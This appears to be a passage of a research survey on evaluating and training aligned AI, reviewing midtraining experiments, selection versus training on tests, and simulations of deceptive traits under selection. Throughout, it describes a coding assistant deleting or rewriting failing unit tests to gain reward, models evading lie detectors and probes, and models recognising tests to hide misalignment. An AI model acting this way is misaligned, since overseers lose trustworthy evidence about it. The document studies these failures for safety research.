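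| Base model | Charter midtraining, tokens | Charter choices after ambiguous examples: control | Same, Charter-midtrained | Charter choices with 2% Coin examples: control | Same, Charter-midtrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50 million | 9% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 22% | 65% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 43% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
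| GLM-4.5-Air, about 110 billion | 190 million | 37% | 90% | 5% | 13% |

More midtraining hardly helped. Baines and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air a billion tokens of Charter documents, about five times the earlier amount, and it still followed the Charter in only 17% of cases after training on data with 2% conflicting examples. In this experiment, removing the 164 conflicting examples raised that rate by 77 percentage points, while adding the extra 800 million or so tokens raised it by 4.

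The override was weaker in the opposite direction. When the researchers added 2% Charter examples to the training of the Coin-midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, its Coin choices fell from 92% to 46%. The paper calls this a reversal, which overstates the result, because the model still chose Coin more often than Charter (38%). This was the only case in which midtraining gave significant resistance to the conflicting examples.

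The damage would have been hard to find by talking to the model. Baines and colleagues quizzed the two Charter-midtrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air on the rules, asked them how they would choose a crew, and gave them general questions where following a rule costs money. The version with the 2% of Coin examples did about as well as the version without them. The version with the Coin examples could explain the Charter and said it preferred rules to profit, yet it chose Coin in 82% of actual assignments. An evaluation based on such questions would have a detection rate close to zero for this fault. Only a test that gives the model the task itself would reveal it.

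A second group of experiments tested whether models would follow rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The researchers taught the models five of the Charter's seven clauses with explicit examples and left the other two to midtraining alone. All the models followed the five demonstrated clauses, including the control, which had never read about the Charter in midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

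Part of this benefit came from worked examples in the midtraining documents. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and ambiguous final examples, the full set of documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%. A version that described the rules without worked examples raised them only to 37%. Developers hope midtraining will cover situations they cannot demonstrate, so it is a problem if much of the effect depends on demonstrations.

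The researchers found something similar with "Python 4", an invented version of the Python programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. The midtraining documents explained its eight rules. The last stage of training used examples that followed four of these rules and never contradicted the other four, but the models used the other four less and less as that stage went on.

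The researchers also tested reinforcement learning as the last stage, rewarding a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model for correct answers to ambiguous assignments. They report that Charter midtraining raised Charter choices by 34% when the last stage used ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In versions that did write out their reasoning, the Charter-midtrained model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and still made the Coin choice.

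Most cells in these tables represent one training seed. Each percentage comes from 3,000 test decisions, so it is precise for that model, but another model trained in the same way could give a different result. The controls give a rough idea of how much results vary. Four controls for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma were trained on 5 to 190 million tokens of ordinary text alone before the ambiguous examples, and afterwards their Charter choices ranged from 26% to 43%. The amount of ordinary text should make little difference, and the results show no steady trend with it, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between two single runs may well be chance. The fall from 90% to 13% is far outside this range, and the two middle-sized models show similar falls. The 11-point gain on the undemonstrated clauses is small enough that it may be chance.

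Other teams disagree about how long the effects of midtraining last. According to Baines and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about the company's constitution for its models improved behaviour in new agent tasks, and that the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

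Differences in the later training data may explain why the experiments' results differ. Fine-tuning unrelated to the tested misbehaviour left most of the effect of positive AI documents in place. Training on mathematics problems, which are also unrelated to safety, can still weaken safe behaviour, which is why the start time made the most difference there. Even a small number of examples that directly reward the opposite behaviour can remove the effect almost completely. Nobody has tested all three kinds of later data on one set of models, so this ordering from least to most damaging is an inference.

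For the coding assistant, it suggests caution about midtraining documents that explain why a programmer should never delete a failing unit test. The documents might help if the later reward never favours deletion. But if even 2% of the rewarded solutions pass because the model deleted a test, the documents could be nearly useless, although the assistant might still describe good testing practice perfectly in conversation. The company should probably check the later examples and rewards first.

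### Evaluating the process instead of the model

All these experiments compare ways of making a model, and test the resulting models only to learn about the methods that produced them. In the short conference talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes basing safety evaluation on this approach. He defines an alignment process as the code that people write to produce a trained and aligned model. A developer would run this code from the beginning in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a small program that decides whether the result counts as a failure.

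The failure criterion can be anything the designers can write down. It might measure unfair treatment, or check whether an AI system has taken control of the simulated world or a malicious actor has used the system to kill everyone in that world. Simulation lets the developer follow a disaster to its end, which is impossible in a real test. Kalai also sees simulation as a way to make broad principles precise, since "don't kill everyone" becomes a condition that a program can check.

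The guarantee is statistical and applies to the process. Suppose the environments are drawn independently from some distribution, and the process fails in a share ε of them. The probability of no failures in n runs is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the process fails in less than 1% of environments, a developer needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 such runs.

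Kalai calls the proposal expensive. Based on figures from the timing study, if each environment required pretraining a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, 299 runs would take about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly five years on the 32 processors that Sam and colleagues used. That excludes the work of building 299 different worlds, each with enough text to train a language model. Dispatch and Python 4 are much smaller because they add an invented world to a model that has already learned from the real one. Kalai says that there is no paper on the idea yet and that its efficiency needs more work.

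The larger assumption is that the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution as the simulated worlds. No theorem can establish this, because the designers choose the distribution. If every evaluator in the simulated worlds is honest, a perfect record is no evidence of how the system would perform under a corrupt one. Kalai argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than one detailed simulation of reality, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. He compares this to testing a treatment on many people, or even animals, before using it on himself. He also warns that the simulators may be too strict or too simple.

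The guarantee also does not hold if the developer kept adjusting the process until it passed these same environments. It covers only the process that was run. If a developer can run simulations only with small models and then applies the recipe to a very large one, the process has changed and the guarantee does not cover the large model.

### What may not carry over to frontier models

Experiments on small models can miss effects that appear in larger ones. In the midtraining study, midtraining had no effect on the smallest model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, at any dose the researchers tried. A laboratory that tested the method only at this size would have abandoned it. At 12 billion parameters, the same method raised Charter choices by 43 points.

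Filtering may have the opposite problem. In the token-filtering experiment, it became more effective as the models grew, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn the filtered subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from material in a user's prompt. Filtering could therefore keep improving with model size for a while and then become less effective.

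Schedules are also hard to transfer to larger training runs. In the timing study, a 20% start means that the model trains on 120 billion tokens before the safety data begins. With a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens, like that of Olmo 3, a 20% start would come after 1.2 trillion tokens, while a start after 120 billion tokens would come at 2%. The experiment cannot show whether the percentage or the token count matters, because every model had the same size and training budget. If the safety data should begin once the model has learned general language, the right start for a larger model might match neither.

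The later stages in these experiments were short as well. Baines and colleagues deliberately kept their instruction tuning to about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training, and they left out its reasoning training and any training on human feedback. Sam and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Frontier developers train much longer after pretraining, which gives later data more opportunity to weaken an early intervention. But Baines and colleagues expect these developers to have better midtraining methods than the public ones copied in the study, so the technique may work better for them.

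Some faults cannot appear in a small model. A model of 1.7 billion parameters is unlikely to recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it, or to work for hours on a real codebase and hide a mistake at the end. The tests consisted mostly of harmful requests, multiple-choice questions and single decisions about an invented shipping business. Sam and colleagues say their approach would need further work for agents, cybersecurity and biological weapons, the areas where companies worry most about their largest models.

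The best partial remedy is to repeat an experiment at several model sizes and see whether the ranking of interventions stays the same. Of the results here, the finding that a few conflicting examples can override Charter midtraining has the strongest such support, since it appeared in models of 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters. The finding about the best time to introduce safety data rests on one model size and, it seems, one pretraining run for each start time. A company could reasonably act on the first result now by checking its fine-tuning data for conflicting examples. It should at least repeat the second experiment with a larger model before using the result to schedule an expensive pretraining run.

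## Using a test to select models or to train them

A developer can use a test for a fault in two ways. It can keep the test until the end of training, then release a model that passes and discard one that fails. Or it can add the test score to the training objective, so that training pushes the model towards passing. A test that is informative when used only to select models can become nearly worthless when models are trained on it.

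### What a pass is worth after selection

In the first section's short calculation, one in ten of the training ideas on a developer's list produces an aligned model, and the test is right about 90% of models of either kind. The even chance that a passing model is aligned follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones:

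(10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = (1/9) × 9 = 1.

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. The rule applies because the developer only accepts or rejects models and never changes them in response to the test result, so the models that pass are a fair sample of all models that would pass.

A candidate passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the developer needs an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs per pass. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%.

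The assumed test may also be more accurate than real ones. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, was unsure whether then-current assessment techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are (1/99) × 2 = 2/99, or about a 2% chance.

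Several weak tests can make up for this if they fail independently. Seven such tests multiply the odds that a passing model is aligned by 2⁷ = 128, which raises the chance to 56%. But if each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, the developer needs about 118 training runs to find one model that passes all seven. If the tests share blind spots, the chance that this model is aligned would be lower than 56%.

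### When the test becomes part of training

Suppose instead that the developer adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the model fails the test. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, improves the objective through many small changes to the model's weights. Suppose also that any misaligned model that fails the test could pass with a slight change to its weights and still be misaligned. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is then to make that change, which leaves the model's aims as they were.

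If the company penalises the coding assistant for every unit test it deletes, the assistant could learn to avoid the penalty by rewriting a failing test to accept the wrong answer. This would be a much smaller change than learning to repair difficult code.

If training moves every failing model to a passing neighbour of the same kind, all models pass. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a passing model has the same 10% chance of being aligned as any other. The table shows what happens if training moves only a fraction of the failing models, with the same fraction for aligned and misaligned ones.

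| Share of failing models that training converts | Models that pass | Training runs per pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (selection only) | 18% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 3.8 | 35% |
| 50% | 59% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even turning one failing model in ten into a passing one does considerable damage, because 81 of every 82 failing models are misaligned. The developer sees only that more models pass and that each passing model costs less.

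The fall towards 10% depends on the conjecture that training finds a nearby misaligned model that passes the test before it finds an aligned one. Bayes' rule cannot show that gradient descent will behave this way.

### The case for training on some tests

Training on a test can also increase the share of aligned models. If training reduces the test's likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, making it useless, it has to raise that share from 10% to 50% to match selection. If it only reduces the ratio to 3, a rise to 25% is enough. Anyone who claims that selection is always better has to show that the increase in aligned models never makes up for the weaker test.

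Training a model to pass a test could help if it starts early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake a good result, so the pressure to pass might shape its aims. If those aims persist as the model becomes more capable, the benefit lasts, even though the finished model could easily fake the same test. Starting later is riskier, because a capable model that already has other aims may learn only to hide them.

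Having a similar version that passes the test doesn't determine where training takes a misaligned model either. If the rest of the objective favours the failing version by 10 units, a 1-unit penalty for failing will hardly move the model. If the rest of the objective scores both versions equally, the same penalty may be enough to move it to the passing version. An aligned model may be just as easy to reach. Ordinary training objectives also contain many scores that correlate somewhat with alignment, so leaving the test out doesn't make the objective neutral.

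Developers should therefore decide separately for each proxy whether to train on it or use it to select models. If they know how to guarantee a property, they should usually do so, even though the corresponding test then becomes useless. For example, the maker of the coding assistant could make customers' unit tests read-only. It should keep a test out of training if it needs the test as evidence and cannot turn it into a design rule. It might even remove training material that teaches models how to pass such tests, although more candidates would then fail. Some proxies are bad training targets. Penalising every admitted mistake, for instance, favours a model that never admits one over an honest model with a few small faults.

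The better use of a test can also depend on how many training runs the developer can afford. Suppose the developer releases the first model that passes, or the last one trained if the budget runs out before any pass. In the original calculation, the chance of releasing an aligned model is 10% with one run, 17% with two, 23% with three and 28% with four. Now suppose training on the test would raise the share of aligned models to 25% but make the test useless. The developer should then train on the test if it can afford at most three runs, and hold the test back if it can afford more.

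*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label training examples. The reward still favoured lies that the detector missed. Some models became honest, while others learned to lie without triggering the detector. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector was more accurate, when they explored fewer new answers during training, and when the penalty for drifting from the original model was stronger.

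*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested training against probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the model soon evaded it and kept the unwanted behaviour, much as the neighbour argument predicts. When they kept refitting the probe as the model changed, the behaviour improved, and a newly fitted probe could still detect the property. In both studies the researchers had labelled examples of the fault, so the results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has labelled.

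The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) concludes that developers should probably train on some proxies, and perhaps many. It suggests this may be safe if the proxies are strong and diverse enough. But diversity is hard to check. If a held-out test responds to the same superficial features as a test used in training, the model may learn to pass both.

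### Learning from each rejection

Few developers would discard a failed model without asking why it failed. Anthropic has described a plan in which developers audit a model at several points and, if they see signs of misalignment, quickly look for the approximate cause. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, try again with what they have learned, and repeat the process. This method lies between selection and training because people use the test results to change the next model.

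Whether this beats plain selection depends on how often a repair removes the cause. In the original calculation, 18 of 100 models pass, and half of those are aligned. The other 82 fail, and 81 of those are misaligned. Suppose the developer repairs each failing model once and every repaired model then passes. If a share r of the repairs to misaligned models remove the cause and the rest only hide it, 10 + 81r of the 100 models end up aligned. To match the 50% that selection gives, r must be about 0.49. Even if each repair means repeating the whole training run, the developer needs only 1.82 runs per passing model, compared with 5.6 for selection, so a somewhat lower r may still be acceptable when runs are expensive.

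Rejections are also evidence about the developer's list of ideas. Suppose the developer is equally likely to face an easy problem, where 20% of its ideas produce an aligned model, or a hard one, where none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But in the hard case a model eventually passes too, and it is always misaligned. If the developer keeps going until something passes, the chance that it ends up with an aligned model is therefore only about 35%. After ten failures the hard case is much more likely, so a model that passes on the eleventh attempt has only a 19% chance of being aligned.

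A developer should therefore count its failures and be more suspicious of a pass that comes after many of them. It can also test ideas in cheap trial runs, use a held-back test to see which ones tend to fail, and use only the best in the expensive run. Unlike drawing repeatedly from the same list, this can improve the candidates.

### Why different motives can pass the same test

A pass leaves open why the model behaved well. The behavioural selection model, which comes from Redwood Research, represents the problem as a causal graph that runs from training reward to influence in deployment. A "motive" in this sense is any internal pattern that makes some actions more likely, and it need not involve feelings or conscious wishes. For the coding assistant, a small version of the graph is:

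motive → actions on training tasks → reward → strength of the motive after training → influence in deployment.

A motive gains influence if it leads to actions that earn reward. Two motives that lead to the same actions in training do equally well, even if they would lead to different actions after release.

In an example with invented numbers, three motives compete inside the assistant: to produce working code, to make the unit tests pass, and to be released. On 95% of the training tasks, all three lead the assistant to repair the code and earn a reward of 1. On the other 5%, the assistant cannot find a repair and can earn the reward only by deleting the failing test, which the last two motives lead it to do. Training runs for 50 rounds, and each round multiplies the strength of each motive by its average reward.

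| Motive | Average reward | Share before training | Share after 50 rounds | Share after 50 rounds if deletion earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce working code | 0.95 | 90% | 41% | 90% |
| Make the unit tests pass | 1.00 | 8% | 47% | 8% |
| Be released | 1.00 | 2% | 12% | 2% |

The flaw affects only one task in twenty, but that is enough to make working code the second strongest motive. The other two motives always lead to the same actions, so this kind of training cannot change their ratio, which stays at 4 to 1 throughout. That ratio depends on their starting strengths, which depend on pretraining and on how easily the network learns each motive.

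Correcting the reward stops the wrong motives from growing but doesn't remove them, because all three motives then earn 0.95 and their shares stay the same. After release, there may be no one comparing a customer's unit tests before and after each change, and the motive to make tests pass could again lead the model to delete tests. The effect of the motive to be released is even harder to predict, because release has already happened.

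*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a process in farming, where some weeds have evolved to look like crops because people were less likely to pull out the ones that did. This did not require the weeds to reason about the farmer. In the same way, selecting models by how they appear can favour a model that only looks aligned, whatever the internal reason.

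Kovařík and colleagues also give a calculation for a coding assistant that starts with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of writing insecure code on each task, it will pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. If the assistant passes them all, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But this depends on the 1% staying fixed. Tests can distinguish two motives only if they lead to different actions during the tests, so if a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and always write secure code in it, the chance of misalignment stays at 50% after any number of tests.

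### A game between evaluator and developer

A company can train for a test even if the score never enters the training objective, because its staff know what the test covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by their importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest published score and may know about other tasks from its private benchmarks. The evaluator first announces how it will choose the test tasks and calculate the score, and the developer then chooses a model.

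If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society when the list is incomplete. This holds even if no test question leaks, because the developer only needs to know the kinds of task on the list.

Their remedy for a single evaluation is to keep the list of tasks private and draw one at random. The developer then does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks the evaluator might have. This can give it a reason to work on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, if it thinks the evaluator might know them.

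The guarantee depends on the developer's beliefs about what the test contains. For example, a developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only in English has no reason to improve the model in other languages. Let B be the largest difference in score that any task can show between two models. Compared with the best possible model, society loses at most 4B times the total variation distance between the importance of the tasks and the developer's beliefs. This distance is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they do not overlap. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.25.

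Repeated evaluations show the developer what the evaluator tests. A score from one task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to draw several tasks, say k, in each round. The variance then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, but the developer sees more tasks. If the developer's initial beliefs match the true importance of the tasks, the loss after t rounds is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, this limit passes B and no longer guarantees anything after 17 rounds of 8 tasks each, or after 134 rounds of one task each.

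The evaluator can counteract this by changing what it tests. In the model, it finds gaps in its coverage, for example through users' complaints, and shifts a share of its test distribution towards those gaps in each round. The faster it shifts, the more tasks it can reveal, because the developer's knowledge goes out of date.

The researchers simulated the game using data from MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions, and ran the game on a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which all drew on the same four skills. The simulated developer divided a fixed budget among the eight skills. The tasks reflect real test results, but both players follow assumed rules, and the researchers trained no new language models.

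In a single round with published tasks, the resulting model stayed well below the social optimum however many tasks the evaluator published. When tasks were drawn at random instead, the model came close to the optimum if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of its own. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of its distribution in each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly. Truong and colleagues consider this the default for many benchmarks, and note that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

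Their formula for the best number of tasks per round is only a rough guide. For a correction rate of 1%, it gives about 10 tasks, while the best number in the simulation was 3. For a rate of 10%, it gives about 12, while the best number was 34, although many other values did almost as well. To use the formula, the evaluator would also have to know its own correction rate and what developers believe, which are both hard to measure. The game also leaves out a drawback of private tests, which is that outsiders cannot easily check whether they are fair or accurate.

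### Benchmarks optimised and benchmarks held out

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how far improvement on known benchmarks carries over to hidden ones. AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten faults, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more hidden from them. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the known benchmarks also improved the score on the hidden one.

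The number of benchmarks seems to matter. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two benchmarks not used in the optimisation, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks, but the winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero.

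The success on all ten hidden benchmarks is partly due to similar material, since the hidden benchmarks for power seeking and privacy were other parts of benchmarks that the agents had optimised. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran audits in which a second model invented new scenarios and scored the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Selecting more strongly on the benchmarks may therefore bring little real improvement beyond a certain point, but the audits covered only four methods for each of two faults, which is too few to be sure.

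A hidden benchmark also loses some of its independence once a developer uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the leading methods before testing them on larger models and in the main audits. They therefore treated it as a validation set and used the audits, which had played no part in the choice, as the final test.

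## Selection over successive generations of models

The calculations in the previous section stop once a model passes an evaluation. But developers usually build the next model on an earlier one, so a fault that one evaluation misses can spread to later versions, and each new evaluation again selects for whatever passes.

The models in this section repeat the loop from evaluation back to training many times. They reduce training to a rule for copying and changing AI systems, and leave out internal use and staged rollout.

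### How Eicher's simulation works

Eicher's simulation, from April 2026, represents each model as a set of beliefs. Each belief b has a test signal a(b), which describes how well it does in an alignment test, and a true value v(b), which describes how good its effects are in the world. For the coding assistant, the habit of deleting failing unit tests has a negative true value but a positive test signal if the evaluation only checks whether the remaining tests pass. Eicher calls a belief with v < 0 and a > 0 deceptive, although nothing in the simulation has intentions.

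An earlier write-up of the project, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, lists the settings. There are 300 models, and each holds 50 beliefs from a shared pool of 3,000. One generation has four steps:

1. The test puts 75 or 100 questions to every model. In the basic version, each question activates a random 10% of the beliefs.
2. The score on a question is the average signal of the active beliefs, weighted by how active each one is. If three beliefs have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and signals of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5, the score is 0.45 + 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.47. The model's test fitness F is its average score over all questions that activate at least one belief.
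3. The program draws the parents of the next generation at random, giving model i the probability exp(βFᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βFⱼ). This rule is called softmax, and β is the selection pressure.
4. Each child copies its parent's beliefs. In some versions, mutation then swaps a few of them for other beliefs from the pool.

If one model's fitness is 0.2 higher than another's, it is 1.2 times as likely to become a parent when β = 1, 2.7 times as likely when β = 5 and 20 times as likely when β = 15. The program runs for 100 generations. It records the models' true value throughout but never uses it for selection.

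### Accuracy against pressure

In the simplest version, a and v follow bell curves around zero with a correlation of ρ, which measures how accurate the test is. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start depends only on ρ. To see why, write the signal as a = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is noise that is independent of v and has the same spread. If each belief is a point with coordinates v and z, the cloud of points is round, so the share of points in any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. The conditions v < 0 and a > 0 each cover half of the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of arccos(ρ). The starting share is therefore

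arccos(ρ)/2π = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

With ρ = 0 the wedge is a right angle, so a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive. With ρ = 0.5 the wedge is 60 degrees, so the share is one sixth, or about 17%. The share falls to about 10% with ρ = 0.8, and with ρ = 0.95 it is still about 5%.

When Eicher raised ρ from 0 to 1, the final true value rose steadily and the share of deceptive beliefs fell. Raising β from 1 to 15 had much less effect and mainly changed how quickly the population settled.

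Because there is no mutation, every model is a copy of one of the 300 originals, and selection can only find the best of them. The average signal of 50 random beliefs has a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages should be about 0.41. That model's average true value should be about ρ times as high, which is 0.20 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.33 for ρ = 0.8. With a larger β, selection finds this model sooner but can't improve it. A developer who only picks among existing models would likewise gain more from a more accurate test than from applying the old one more strictly.

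Luck also matters a good deal, because by the end of a run most models descend from one or a few originals. At ρ = 0.8, the expected number of deceptive beliefs in a set of 50 is about five, but anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. This explains why Eicher found considerable variation between runs even with an accurate test. A real industry goes through its history only once, so its outcome could be far from the average of the simulated runs.

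The deceptive ratio, the share of a model's beliefs that are deceptive, is also a poor measure of progress, and true value is a better one. Selection removes beliefs with a negative signal, which never count as deceptive, however harmful they are. At ρ = 0.5, choosing the best of 300 models should raise the ratio from 17% to about 20%, even though the average true value also rises.

### The three-cluster case

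Eicher's next version draws beliefs from three clusters. The benign cluster has a mean true value of 0.7 and a mean signal of 0.7, the neutral cluster has means of 0.1 and 0.2, and the deceptive cluster has means of −0.7 and 0.7. The test therefore gives benign and deceptive beliefs the same score on average.

When the deceptive cluster made up 0.1 of the pool, the final deceptive ratio was 0.318. The earlier write-up describes the final proportion as higher than the initial one even when few beliefs are deceptive at first, and calls this "a troubling result". Selection appears to have tripled the number of deceptive beliefs.

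However, the figure of 0.1 is the size of a cluster, while the ratio counts every belief with v < 0 and a > 0, whichever cluster it came from. In the published settings, true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster and signals have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the clusters overlap a great deal.

| Cluster | Beliefs with v < 0 | Beliefs with a > 0 | Beliefs that count as deceptive |
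|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8% | 99% | 8% |
| Neutral | 42% | 75% | 31% |
| Deceptive | 92% | 99% | 91% |

With a deceptive cluster of 0.1, the ratio therefore starts at about 0.27 to 0.30, depending on how the program rescales the other two clusters. The real increase is between 0.02 and 0.05, not 0.22. Removing every belief with a negative signal would by itself bring the ratio to between 0.30 and 0.34, which is enough to explain the final figure. That figure is not evidence that testing causes deception, but it does show that this kind of selection fails to remove deceptive beliefs, because the test does not distinguish them from benign ones.

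### What mutation adds

Mutation allows later models to score higher than the best of the 300 original models. If the 1% mutation rate applies to each belief separately, an average of 0.5 beliefs change in each child model, or about 150 across the population per generation. Selection keeps the changes that score well.

At β = 15, mutation raised the mean final fitness from 0.698 to 0.962. The expected best score from 300 random draws from this pool is about 0.70, so selection without mutation had only found the fittest member of the starting population.

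Stronger selection made the mutating models slightly worse, lowering their mean true value from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. The mix of beliefs in the pool explains the direction and rough size of this change. The pool in these runs was 30% benign, 30% neutral and 40% deceptive, with an average true value of −0.04. Strong selection removes the neutral beliefs because they score badly, which leaves benign and deceptive beliefs in a ratio of 3 to 4, with an average of −0.10. With 50% benign and 20% deceptive beliefs, the same selection would have raised the average from 0.24 to 0.30. The harm from stronger selection therefore depends on the chosen proportions.

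Eicher also tried a different way of activating beliefs. The program gives each belief and question a random vector of 16 numbers, and a question activates the beliefs whose vectors resemble its own. This is meant to imitate genetic linkage, in which a harmful trait spreads because it sits next to a useful one. The method had little effect on fitness without mutation (0.712) but raised it to 0.992 with mutation. Because the vectors are random, beliefs that resemble each other need not be about the same subject, so the simulation cannot show what happens if a company tests file handling thoroughly and honesty hardly at all.

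Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 150 had extremely weak effects. More questions reduce the noise in a model's score but don't change the signals. If the evaluation of the coding assistant can't detect a rewritten unit test, using six times as many coding problems won't help.

### Tests that change over time

The last set of simulations changes the tests. In one scenario, the evaluator regularly adds questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. In another, the evaluator's detection improves, so the correlation between signal and true value rises step by step. Eicher compared each scenario with an unchanged baseline, using 53 runs per scenario and correcting the p-values for the number of comparisons. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

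| Scenario | Change in test fitness | Change in true value | Change in deceptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions cover more beliefs | +0.005 (p = 0.470) | – | – |
| Questions overlap more | +0.137 (p < 0.001) | – | – |
| Mutation | +0.150 (p < 0.001) | – | – |
| New questions about deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (p = 0.104) | −0.060 (p = 0.017) | – |
| Better detection | −0.101 (p < 0.001) | +0.048 (p = 0.059) | −0.044 (p = 0.008) |
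| New questions, better detection and mutation | −0.006 (p = 0.554) | +0.122 (p < 0.001) | −0.087 (p < 0.001) |

Adding new questions about deceptive beliefs made the models worse when the evaluator changed nothing else. Eicher suggests that the new questions may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts. A simpler explanation is that, under the fitness formula, a deceptive belief has a positive signal by definition, so a model gains points whenever a question activates it. An evaluator that asks more about such beliefs without scoring them differently therefore rewards them more often. For the coding assistant, this would mean adding many tasks likely to make it rewrite a unit test and counting each rewritten test as a success.

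Better detection makes the test more accurate, which lowers the scores it gives to the same beliefs. Some of the 0.101 fall in test fitness, which Eicher treats as a serious economic drawback, is therefore probably just the removal of undeserved points. The earlier write-up describes the fall as stepwise, which fits an evaluator whose standards change at intervals. Some of the fall in the deceptive ratio may also be an artefact, because a belief stops counting as deceptive once its signal turns negative, even if every model keeps it. The gain in true value avoids both problems, but it is only borderline significant (p = 0.059).

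The combined scenario has by far the best result for true value. Eicher attributes this to synergy between its three parts and concludes that no single intervention is enough. There is some support for an interaction. New questions changed true value by −0.060 and better detection changed it by +0.048, for a total of −0.012, and it is not obvious how mutation alone could account for the remaining 0.13.

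However, the experiment does not show which features interact, because Eicher ran the baseline, each feature alone and all three together, but none of the three pairs. Eicher acknowledges that the pairs remain to be tested. In the settings published with the earlier write-up, the combined scenario also had an evaluator that aimed for a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9, updated the test more often, and used a type of question that covers more beliefs. If the final study kept these settings, part of the apparent synergy may come from a better evaluator.

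Better detection and mutation are probably the most informative pair to run together. Without mutation, most of the variety is gone by the time the evaluator improves, so few alternatives remain for a better test to select. Mutation keeps supplying harmless replacements. If this pair alone came close to +0.122, a developer could do without the continual search for new questions.

In the combined scenario, true value rose and the deceptive ratio fell, with no detectable loss of test fitness. This result is useful but more modest than the study's conclusion, which also states that the scenario significantly improved all three measures, including fitness. Fitness changed by −0.006 with an adjusted p of 0.554, so there is no evidence that it improved.

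### Drift in a model that developers keep modifying

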